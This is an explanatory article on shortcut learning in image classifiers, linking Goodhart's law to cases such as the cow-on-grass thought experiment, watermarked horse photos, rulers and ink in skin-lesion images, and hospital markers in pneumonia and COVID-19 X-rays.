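# Goodhart-style proxies in vision models: how a cue that predicts the label replaces the intended concept

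## The cue, the concept and Goodhart's law

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning system gives right answers for a reason its builders did not intend, and wrong ones when that reason stops applying. A familiar example in computer vision is a program that recognises an object by its surroundings. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes networks that appear to classify cows well but fail on cows outside the usual grassy landscape, because the networks had learned to use grass as the predictor for "cow". Goodhart's law, from economics, describes a related pattern in which a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control.

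### What a classifier learns from

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one name from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. The builders collect photographs, label each one with the correct answer, and run a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels. The network therefore learns from labeled examples rather than from a written description of what a cow looks like.

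The procedure lowers a number called the training loss. For each photograph, the network outputs a probability for every label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. If the network gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 on a photograph of a cow, the loss is about 0.11; at a probability of 0.1, it is about 2.3. Training averages the loss over all the photographs and changes the weights in small steps that lower the average. This is called empirical risk minimisation.

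A low training loss could mean only that the network has memorised its photographs. The builders therefore set aside part of the collection before training, called the held-out test set, and measure accuracy on it afterwards. They normally choose it at random, so that the training and test pictures come from the same distribution, with cows, camels, pastures and deserts in the same proportions apart from chance differences.

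The random split discards useful information. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that people, rather than nature, shuffle data, and gives the example of MNIST, a popular collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed them so that the training and test sets would be similar. This removed the information about which properties of a digit stay the same from one writer to the next.

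### Concepts, cues and shortcuts

The intended concept is what the classifier's builders want it to recognise, here the animal in the picture. A core feature, such as a camel's hump, belongs to that concept and still predicts the label when the surroundings change. A cue is any other feature that predicts the label in the training data, such as the grass, a photographer's signature or the object's position in the frame. The link between cue and label is a spurious correlation, which holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. A distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on, and it can weaken, remove or reverse that link.

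Researchers disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if they do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, instead define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, object that a correlation can be perfect in the data and still be spurious. This objection seems right, and a perfect correlation is arguably the worst case, because the training data then contain no photograph that counts against the cue. Steinmann and colleagues define spuriousness relative to the intended task, which cannot be determined from the images alone. The lake behind a bird is a spurious feature if the classifier is meant to separate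 waterbirds from landbirds by the bird's appearance, but it is the relevant feature if the classifier is meant to identify the habitat, in which case the bird is the distraction.

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions, such as those of the real world. A decision rule here is the relation between input and output that a network has learned. As a toy example, they trained a small network of three fully connected layers to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing on pictures that broke the arrangement, because it had learned the objects' positions, not their shapes.

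At least three rules fit those training pictures: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. A test set with the same arrangement cannot show which rule a model learned. A person would use shape without thinking about it, but nothing in the data favors shape over the other two.

### Why a cue can be dependable

A cue is useful to a classifier only if it reliably predicts the label, and cues often do. Sometimes the cue and the label are correlated in the world as well as in the dataset. In the bird example, Steinmann and colleagues suppose that a bird's build and abilities determine both where it lives and whether people call it a waterbird. Habitat and label then share a common cause, so they are correlated in any representative sample of bird photographs.

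Selection can produce the same effect. People photograph cows mostly in pastures and camels mostly in deserts, so animal and background may be more strongly correlated in a dataset than in the world. The way someone assembled the dataset can also create the correlation. Steinmann and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every waterbird picture carries a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does, although nothing about the birds themselves connects them to the signature.

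Ye and colleagues note that a feature can also correlate with a label by chance, especially in a small dataset. More data from the same source weakens a chance correlation, but not one produced by a common cause or biased data collection. Geirhos and colleagues report that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

How a cue fails depends on where it comes from. A cue that has a natural link to the label, such as pasture behind a cow, will hold for most new pictures and fail on unusual ones, such as a cow on a beach. A photographer's signature can stop working altogether when the pictures come from someone else. Arjovsky and colleagues propose looking for differences between sources. If 80% of cows stand on green pasture in pictures from one country and 90% in pictures from another, the difference suggests that pasture isn't part of being a cow. Pooling and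 shuffling the two sets removes this evidence.

### Cows and camels in numbers

Arjovsky and colleagues posed the cow and camel problem as a thought experiment. Adding numbers shows why a model can learn an unintended rule instead of the intended one. Suppose a collection has 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. If a group is all the images that share one combination of label and cue, the collection has four groups: 475 cows on grass, 25 cows on sand, 475 camels on sand and 25 camels on grass.

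The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" is right on 950 of the 1,000 training photographs and on about 95% of held-out photographs from the same source. A rule based on the animal alone might be right 93% of the time, whatever the ground, because some animals are far away or half hidden. It would make 70 errors in training, compared with 50 for the ground rule. A procedure that picks the rule with the lower average error would therefore choose the ground rule.

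New photographs may have a different mix of backgrounds. If the background is random, the ground rule's accuracy falls to 50%, the same as chance. If the association is reversed, so that 95% of cows stand on sand and 95% of camels on grass, it falls to 5%. The animal rule stays at 93% in both cases. For comparison, the table also includes a list that stores every training photograph with its label and guesses on anything else.

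| Rule | Training photographs | Held-out, same source | Random backgrounds | Reversed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised list | 100% | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Ground | 95% | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Animal | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |

The ground rule is 95% accurate overall, but it gets all 50 conflicting examples wrong, those in which the cue points to one label and the animal to the other. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is therefore 0%, while the animal rule's is 93%. Ye and colleagues write out both the average loss over all examples and the largest average loss in any group. Ordinary training minimizes only the first, in which 50 photographs out of 1,000 have little weight.

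In this example, a network cannot improve its accuracy by using the animal as well as the ground. Suppose the animal rule's errors are independent of the ground, and a photograph shows an animal that looks like a cow but stands on sand. The chance that a camel stands on sand and is mistaken for a cow is 0.95 × 0.07, or 0.0665. The chance that a cow stands on sand and looks like a cow is 0.05 × 0.93, or 0.0465. In the training data, the odds are therefore about 59 to 41 in favour of a camel. A classifier that combined both sources of information optimally for these data would still follow the ground whenever they disagreed, but with less confidence.

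The result depends on a narrow margin. If 90% of the animals stood on their usual ground instead of 95%, the animal rule would have the lower training error. The arithmetic also shows only which rule has the lower average error. It doesn't explain why gradient descent, which lowers the loss step by step, learns some cues more readily than others.

Arjovsky and colleagues give a second example, using numerical variables instead of images. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The noise between X₁ and Y has variance σ², and the noise between Y and X₂ has variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y from both variables has a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂. When σ² is 10, these weights are about 0.09 and 0.91, because X₂ tracks Y with less noise than X₁ does. If someone then sets X₂ to one million by hand, the prediction rises to about 909,000 without any change in Y. A prediction from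 X₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 at any noise level, and changing X₂ does not affect it. It is less accurate on the original data, though, so an ordinary fit uses X₂ as well.

### Why the usual check misses it

Held-out data are meant to catch overfitting. An overfitted rule matches the training pictures through peculiarities of those pictures, so it fails on new ones even when they come from the same source. The memorised list is the extreme case. Its accuracy drops from 100% on the training pictures to about 50% on unseen ones, and the builders can see the drop before anyone uses the system.

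The grass rule shows no such drop. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish overfitting features, which fail on test data from the same distribution, from shortcut features, which pass that test and fail only when the distribution changes. They describe a network that learns a shortcut as generalising in an unintended direction. Here, it applies the grass rule consistently to new pictures of grass, so its held-out score stays at 95%. Exposing the shortcut requires testing on pictures that differ systematically from the training data, and choosing those pictures requires some idea of what the cue might be.

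### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England when central banks adopted monetary targets in the early 1970s. He describes what happened in an encyclopaedia entry that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). Each country targeted the measure of the money supply that had so far shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures chosen as targets. Goodhart remarked at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation without deeper analysis.

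The wording has changed since. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) quotes a version from Goodhart's 1984 book in which the party relying on the regularity is a government. The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) described statistics that give true readings when used for observation and false ones when used for control, with the money-supply measure sterling M3 as the prime example. The popular form, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities. McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following a 1996 chapter on accountability by Keith Hoskin. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, takes the popular form as its starting point for machine learning.

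In Goodhart's account, the regularity collapses because people respond to the target. Those it governs have a reason to adjust their behaviour to meet it, and the authorities have a reason to look away so that they can claim success. *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) applies the idea to prediction models and still assumes that people respond. The training data are clean, and agents later manipulate the inputs at a known cost. Cows, by contrast, do not move in response to a classifier that relies on grass to recognise them.

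Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use a broader definition. A Goodhart effect occurs when "optimization causes a collapse of the statistical relationship" between a goal and its proxy, and some of their four variants don't need anyone to react. The cow example fits even this definition only loosely, since training leaves the link between cows and grass as strong as before. Training chooses among rules by their score. A builder who chose from the table by training accuracy would take the memorised list, and one who chose by held-out accuracy would take the ground rule, so neither would get the rule that works on a beach.

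This process involves several proxies. The label stands in for the concept because the builders can label a photograph "cow" but cannot write out what makes something a cow. Training error and benchmark accuracy both stand in for performance in real use, and Geirhos and colleagues warn that a dataset is useful only while it remains a good proxy for the ability one cares about. Inside the network, a cue such as grass becomes a proxy for the concept once the network's decisions depend on it. People chose the labels and the error measure knowing that they were substitutes, but nobody chose the grass, which the network came to use because it happened to reduce training error. Strathern's wording therefore applies directly to training error, which the builders made a target, and only indirectly to the grass.

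## Early and medical cases, from the tank story to COVID-19 X-rays

The cows on grass were a thought experiment with invented counts, but real cases go back more than a century. They vary in how much they prove. In some, a researcher mentions in passing that a classifier seemed to depend on a cue, and gives no figures. Others measure a correlation, finding that the answers go with the cue or that accuracy falls on pictures from elsewhere, though causes other than reliance on the cue could produce the same pattern. The strongest evidence comes from an intervention, in which someone changes only the cue in an image and checks whether the answer changes.

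### Clever Hans and the tank detector

One name for the problem, "Clever Hans", comes from a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited in the early 1900s. Von Osten asked questions, such as sums, and Hans tapped out the answers with his hoof. A commission of 13 people, including a vet, several schoolteachers and a circus manager, investigated in 1904 and found no trickery.

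The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran some trials in which Hans could not see the questioner and others in which the questioner did not know the answer. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst found the reason by watching the questioners, who tensed slightly as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it. Von Osten did not know he was doing this.

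Testing Hans on more sums would not have exposed the horse's reliance on the questioner's movements, because each new sum came with a questioner who knew the answer. Held-out photographs of cows have the same problem when every cow appears with grass. Pfungst broke the link between cue and answer by removing the cue. Some critics think he should also have acted out the same movements to make Hans give wrong answers, which he never managed to do. Machine-learning researchers now call a model that is right for the wrong reason a "Clever Hans" predictor.

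The best-known machine example is probably fiction. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs of woods. The network classifies the held-out photographs correctly, but when the Pentagon tries it on new ones, it does no better than chance. Someone then notices that the photographer took the tank pictures on cloudy days and the pictures of empty woods on sunny ones.

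In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen collected many versions of this story, going back to 1992, none of which leads to a primary source. The versions differ on whether the network had learned to detect clouds, shadows, the time of day, or a difference in how a laboratory developed two rolls of film. They also differ on whether the tanks were American, Soviet or made of plywood. The tanks appear on sunny days in the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1992 version, but on cloudy days in a 2008 version by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

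The earliest trace of the tank story is an audience question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in a 2013 email to Yudkowsky. At a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, he wrote, a speaker showed that a network could learn to detect tanks. Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with the tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the other from a cloudy one, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim, but he did not claim that anyone checked.

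Branwen thinks the talk may have concerned work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built a tank detector for aerial photographs in the early 1960s. Kanal remembered the detector as successful enough that the Army classified the final reports. Project documents show that the team was already using an operation that removes absolute brightness from an image. Branwen suspects that people repeated Fredkin's question until they were treating it as a finding, while secrecy kept Kanal and Randall from publishing anything that would correct it. He concludes that the failure probably never happened. The tank story is weaker evidence than even a passing remark, because nobody on record claims to have seen the failure.

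Branwen also argues that the legend exaggerates a real but modest problem. Engineers now routinely standardise the brightness of images and vary it at random during training, and they often start from a network that has already learned edges and shapes from a million varied photographs. These practices make it unlikely that a network will end up detecting only brightness. He asks why, if such failures are common, people keep repeating a fiction instead of citing real systems that failed in use.

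His own list of real examples weakens the argument somewhat. The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich described a project to recognise 54 classes of insects. The specimens came in boxes sorted by class, and student workers photographed one box at a time, in alcohol. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, which shows the pixels that most affect the output, highlighted the bubbles instead of the insects. Changing the brightness of the photographs would not have helped, because bubbles have edges and shapes. Dietterich's lesson was to randomise the order of photography even without knowing what this controls for.

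### Naming the dataset

Both stories depend on a photographic session leaving a trace in its pictures. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, measured how strong such traces are. They drew 1,000 images at random from each of 12 popular object-recognition datasets and trained a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that separates classes with flat boundaries, to identify which dataset an image came from. It was right on 39% of new images, compared with about 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising with more training images.

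Some of this is unsurprising, since one collection has more city streets and another more countryside. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test on cropped images of cars from five collections. The classifier reached 61% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. The cars themselves differed, with mostly side views in Caltech-101, many racing cars in ImageNet, and small objects often blocking part of the car in LabelMe.

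To see how this affects an ordinary classifier, they trained a car classifier on each of six collections and tested each classifier on all six. The scores below are average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with a car above pictures without one. A perfect score is 100.

| Training collection | Score on the same collection | Average score on the other five | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
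| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 30% |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 | 28% |
| PASCAL VOC | 35.2 | 32.6 | 7% |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 | 40% |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 | 73% |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 | 61% |

On average the score fell from 53.4 to 27.5. Torralba and Efros remark that a drop of this size would move the winner of the PASCAL competition to near the bottom. The Caltech-101 classifier scores almost perfectly on its own dataset but is among the worst on others, so a classifier's score on its own dataset is a poor guide to which training set is best.

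Part of the drop comes from some collections being harder than others, rather than from cues. When the task was to find people instead of cars, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet and an average of 33.9 on the other collections, a figure raised by the easy pictures in Caltech-101 and MSRC. Torralba and Efros suggest several sources of bias: which pictures the builders chose, how photographers frame an object, how people assign labels, and what a collection includes as examples of "not a car". They tested the last source by adding other collections' negative pictures to the test set, and performance fell by about 20% for three of the six collections. This evidence is correlational. It shows that collections differ and that classifiers do worse as a result, but it doesn't identify the feature responsible in any one picture.

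Dataset builders responded over the next decade with much larger collections gathered from the web. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the naming test on YFCC, which comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and on CC and DataComp, which come from the wider internet. They trained a modern network on a million images from each. It correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, where guessing would give 33.3%. Across all 20 combinations of three collections out of six, accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%. Even a network with only about 7,000 adjustable numbers reached 72.4% on the original three.

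The networks might have used a technical trace, such as each collection's typical level of image compression. Liu and He blurred the training and test images, added noise, distorted the colours or reduced the resolution, then trained again. Accuracy was still 68.4% with images of only 32 by 32 pixels. Compression is therefore unlikely to explain most of the result, but the networks could still have used traces that survive shrinking, such as an overall colour cast.

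They also checked for memorisation by splitting a single collection into three random parts and training a network to tell the parts apart. With up to 10,000 images in each part and no random alterations, the network could memorise every training image, but its accuracy on new ones stayed at about 33%, the same as guessing. With 100,000 in each part, it could not learn the training images either. A network can identify the source of a new image only if the sources differ.

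People found the task hard. Liu and He recruited 20 machine-learning researchers, let them browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked, and had each classify 100 new ones. They averaged 45.4% accuracy, and the 14 with experience in computer vision did no better than the rest. Some noticed that DataComp has many white backgrounds, or that YFCC has many pictures of people and scenery. Liu and He concede that the patterns their networks used remain largely unclear. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) reopens the question of what the naming test measures.

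When the label is the image's source, a classifier that identifies the source is doing its task correctly. Source cues become a problem when someone trains an ordinary classifier on several sources that contain the labels in different proportions. If one website supplied most of the horse pictures, anything that marks a picture as coming from that website would help to predict "horse".

### The wolf and the husky

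Liu and He's volunteers could see little of what separated the collections. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) tested whether people notice an easily visible cue. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 hand-picked photographs of wolves and huskies, in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability, using features from an early layer of a Google image network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

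The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of which were right. In the other two, the classifier had labelled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky on snow as a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, a method that Ribeiro and his co-authors introduced in the paper. LIME fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour around one image to find the regions that contribute most to the prediction. Three independent readers judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

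| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Fifteen trained students missed the snow even though they had seen both mistakes, and almost all found it when the explanation highlighted it. The sample is small. Everyone also saw the explanations second, and no comparison group looked at the pictures again without them, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice.

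The experiment studied people, and it doesn't show how often a network would learn to rely on snow from photographs that nobody had arranged. Retellings tend to omit this. Branwen quotes a 2017 article that presents the wolf classifier's failure as an accident, and he wonders whether students in 25 years will hear that ecologists built it to count wolves.

Ribeiro and his co-authors also report a text example in which the misleading cues were already in the data. In a standard collection of newsgroup posts, headers and author names are strong clues to whether a post is about Christianity or atheism. A classifier trained on the original posts scored 94.0% on the usual test set. A second, trained after many of the words that would not generalize were removed, scored 88.6%. On web pages from other sources, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. Choosing by test-set accuracy would have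 meant picking the classifier that generalized worse, as with the ground rule for cows and camels.

### A source tag on the horses

A copyright tag in the corner of some horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007 is a cleaner case, because nobody planted it and researchers later both added and removed it. Vision researchers used this benchmark of 9,963 pictures for years to compare methods. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the benchmark's builders gathered the pictures from Flickr automatically, and that the horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports that about one in five horse pictures had such a tag.

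They compared two classifiers. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of many small image patches. The other was a deep neural network pretrained on other images and then fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC. Both had excellent test accuracy on horses, so the benchmark gave no reason to suspect either.

To see what each classifier depended on, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts from the output score, for example the score for "horse", and passes it back through the model until it reaches the pixels. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

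Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, and zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j. If a unit has a relevance of 10 and received contributions of 3 and 1 from two others, those two get 7.5 and 2.5. The shares add up to the original score at every layer, so the result is a map of how much of the "horse" score each pixel accounts for.

The map highlighted the horse and its rider for the deep network, but the lower left corner, where the tag was, for the Fisher vector classifier. Because such a map is an observation about one model and one image and could mislead, Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score fell significantly, while the deep network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed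 from "car" to "horse". Pfungst's experiments had not planted a cue in this way, and the result is about as direct as evidence can be that the classifier relied on the tag.

Only a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, so the classifier must have used something else for the rest. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the maps for all the horse pictures by similarity, a procedure they call spectral relevance analysis, and found four patterns: a horse with its rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in portrait pictures, and the tag in landscape pictures. A classifier can therefore use a core feature in one picture and a cue in another to assign the same label.

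The deep network had its own fault, which the researchers had missed when they inspected maps by hand. It accepted only square pictures, so the software padded the edges of other shapes. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a cue. Changing how the software filled the edges strongly affected the output. The cue came from a processing step that the engineers had added for convenience, not from the photographers.

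The preprint of *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (2019) says that the horse tags went undetected for almost a decade, even though the data were public and teams competed on them. Lapuschkin and colleagues say the classifier had "overfitted" the benchmark. It did well on the held-out pictures, where the same tags appeared, so it had not overfitted in the narrower sense of the word.

### Rulers and ink beside skin lesions

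Medical images carry similar traces, often because of a doctor's own suspicion. A dermatologist who is worried about a mole may lay a ruler next to it before photographing it, so rulers appear more often in photographs of malignant moles than of harmless ones.

Narla and colleagues mentioned in a 2018 commentary, *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, that their algorithm seemed more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. This passing remark has become one of the most repeated examples in the field. Branwen, who found the story in press coverage of the same group's work, points out that it is unclear how the researchers detected the problem or what they did about it. Nobody seems to have reported adding rulers to pictures of harmless moles and counting how many diagnoses changed.

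Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious lesion with a purple skin marker. In a 2019 study in *JAMA Dermatology*, Winkler and colleagues tested how this ink affected a classifier already on the market, using images of the same 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink. Without ink, the classifier recognised 22 of the melanomas and raised a false alarm on 17 of the harmless moles. With ink, it recognised all 23 melanomas, but false alarms rose to 58. Its specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly passed, fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. When the researchers cropped the images to remove the ink, specificity rose to 97.2%.

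The comparison intervenes on the image and shows that ink changes the diagnosis. It is less clear that this is a fault. Branwen argues that purple ink signals a doctor's concern, which is real information about the lesion, and that a classifier that uses it could be more accurate in practice, since realistic training pictures include some ink. He would want a field trial that follows up with patients and checks the diagnoses.

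The objection holds if the task is to predict the biopsy result from everything in the photograph, because ink is then fair evidence. But a doctor usually consults such a system for a second opinion on the skin, and a classifier that responds to ink partly repeats the doctor's own initial judgment. It would also make errors in a clinic where staff mark every lesion, or none. Winkler and colleagues did not show how often that happens, so the size of the harm in practice is unknown.

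### The hospital as a sign of pneumonia

A chest X-ray can show where it was taken as well as what is wrong with the patient. In a 2017 remark included in Branwen's list, Dan Piponi said that a network at his workplace had used the annotations on X-rays to identify the hospital, which helped because hospitals specialise in different injuries. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues measured the effect in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

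Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Anything in the picture that distinguished Mount Sinai from the NIH would therefore help to predict pneumonia. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital system, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One visible difference was the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right.

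They measured performance by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The counts and percentages imply that Mount Sinai supplied about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the two larger collections but only about 20% of the other images. A rule that ignores the lungs, ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, and orders X-rays from the same source at random should therefore have an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues report 0.861.

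A network trained on both collections together had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospital systems and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. That drop alone doesn't establish a cause, because patients and equipment also differed between the places. Performance was significantly worse at outside hospitals in only three of the five comparisons between inside and outside hospitals.

Zech and colleagues therefore manipulated the training data. They first selected X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH so that pneumonia was equally common in both, and the resulting model did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on new ones from the two training sources. They then made pneumonia ten times as common in one source as in the other. Performance improved on new images from those sources but not on images from Indiana. The kinds of patients and scanners had stayed the same, and only the link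 between hospital and diagnosis had changed. The experiment shows that strengthening this link raises the test score without making the model any better elsewhere. It cannot show which mark in a given X-ray mattered, because it changed the selection of images rather than the images themselves.

The case also shows how pooling data from several hospitals to avoid depending on any one of them can backfire. Liu and He got their best average result by combining their web collections, but pooling X-rays from the two hospital systems gave the network a cue that neither collection contained alone. A mark that appears on every X-ray from one system can't help predict pneumonia within that system. It becomes predictive only when the dataset also includes X-rays from a place with a different mark and a different rate of disease.

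### COVID-19 X-rays

In 2020, many groups built classifiers to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Hardly any hospital had published large sets of X-rays from patients both with and without the disease, so researchers often took the positive images from a public repository that had gathered them from many places, and the negative ones from a collection that predated the pandemic, such as the NIH's. An image's source therefore predicted its label almost perfectly, even more reliably than it had at Zech's hospitals.

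DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a classifier of this kind. Its AUC was above 0.99 on held-out X-rays from the original sources but below 0.8 on X-rays from other hospitals. Saliency maps often highlighted areas outside the lungs, such as text markers at the edge of the image, which suggested that the classifier used them as cues. The researchers confirmed this by altering images, for example by moving such markers from one X-ray to another, which shifted the classifier's scores.

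They also warn that testing in new hospitals, which many people regard as the proper safeguard, exposes a cue only if the cue fails there. For instance, staff in many hospitals X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, so a classifier that relied on signs of the machine could do well in all those hospitals. It would still detect how ill the staff thought the patient was, and would be little use for the mild cases that screening is supposed to find. Good accuracy in new hospitals is reassuring, but it doesn't establish that the classifier detects the disease.

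These medical studies date from 2018 to 2021, and most concern convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, trained for a single diagnosis. Researchers have continued to report similar failures. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review of shortcut learning across many uses of AI, lists hospital identifiers and scanner properties among the cues that affect medical image classifiers. It treats the problem as a general result of how people train and evaluate such systems, since similar failures appear in text and sensor data. Such a review shows that reports keep coming from different fields, but hospitals cannot use it to estimate how likely a given product is to fail, because it is more likely to include studies that find a shortcut than studies that look for one and find nothing.

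*What Are We Really Measuring?* describes using the dataset-naming test on 15 large public collections of brain MRI scans to measure how much the collections differ. Researchers often pool scans like these to get enough patients. If a network can identify which collection a scan came from, it has a possible cue for any disease that is more common in some collections than in others, just as the token at the edge of an X-ray became a cue for pneumonia.

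## Backgrounds, texture and invisible patterns in everyday photographs

From 2018 onwards, several groups found that standard classifiers trained on everyday photographs also depended on things other than the intended object. The problem was less obvious than in the COVID-19 X-ray collections, where almost every source supplied only one label, because everyday photographs come from thousands of people and their quirks might be expected to cancel out. Much of this work used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million web photographs in 1,000 classes on which researchers train and compare networks. Nobody deliberately added cues to ImageNet, but it contained a few by accident, such as a watermark on many pictures of cartons.

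### The same animals in new places

Biologists survey wildlife with camera traps, which take a picture when they sense heat or movement. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used these pictures to study how well models recognize animals in new surroundings. A camera trap stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses what to include. The dataset has 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, covering 15 kinds of animal.

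The researchers took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on pictures that ten of the cameras took on even-numbered days. They then tested it on pictures from the same ten cameras on odd-numbered days, and on pictures from nine cameras not used in training. The region and the species were the same in both tests. The network misclassified 19.1% of the animals at the familiar locations and 41.0% at the new ones.

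Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error to 8.1% at familiar locations and 19.6% at new ones. The gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, but the error still more than doubled when the location changed. More pictures from the same cameras helped little. In a supplementary run on cropped animals, training on all the available pictures instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy at new locations only from 80.6% to 83.4%.

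Each camera recorded its own mix of species, so a distinctive rock or bush could help predict the animal, much as a metal token helped predict pneumonia. This is plausible, but Beery and colleagues did not edit the pictures to test it. The new locations also differed in camera model, lighting and viewing angle, which cropping would not correct. Cropping also makes the animal larger, so the smaller gap does not measure the effect of the background alone.

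Finding an animal carried over to new locations better than naming it. Beery and colleagues also trained detectors, which draw a box around an animal, and counted a detection as correct if the box overlapped enough with a human-drawn one. The detectors scored about 77 out of 100 at familiar locations and 71 at new ones. When the detectors could use the best of several frames taken in quick succession, the difference almost disappeared.

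*Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues, 2026) reports that a planted background cue can lead a network to mislabel birds it still finds. The team trained networks to outline birds and label them as landbirds or waterbirds. In one training set the background carried no information about the kind of bird, and in the other it matched the kind of bird 95% of the time. For one standard network, switching from the first set to the second raised the share of bird pixels assigned to the wrong kind of bird from 5.7% to 12.6%, but raised the share it missed only from 2.6% to 4.0%.

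Beery and colleagues also give a real example of the cow on a beach. A commercial recognition service labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a picture of cows by the sea, its five most confident labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but no cow. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often the service failed. The camera-trap data are still used as a test. *WildIng* (2026) uses them alongside pictures from the African savanna to study recognition across regions.

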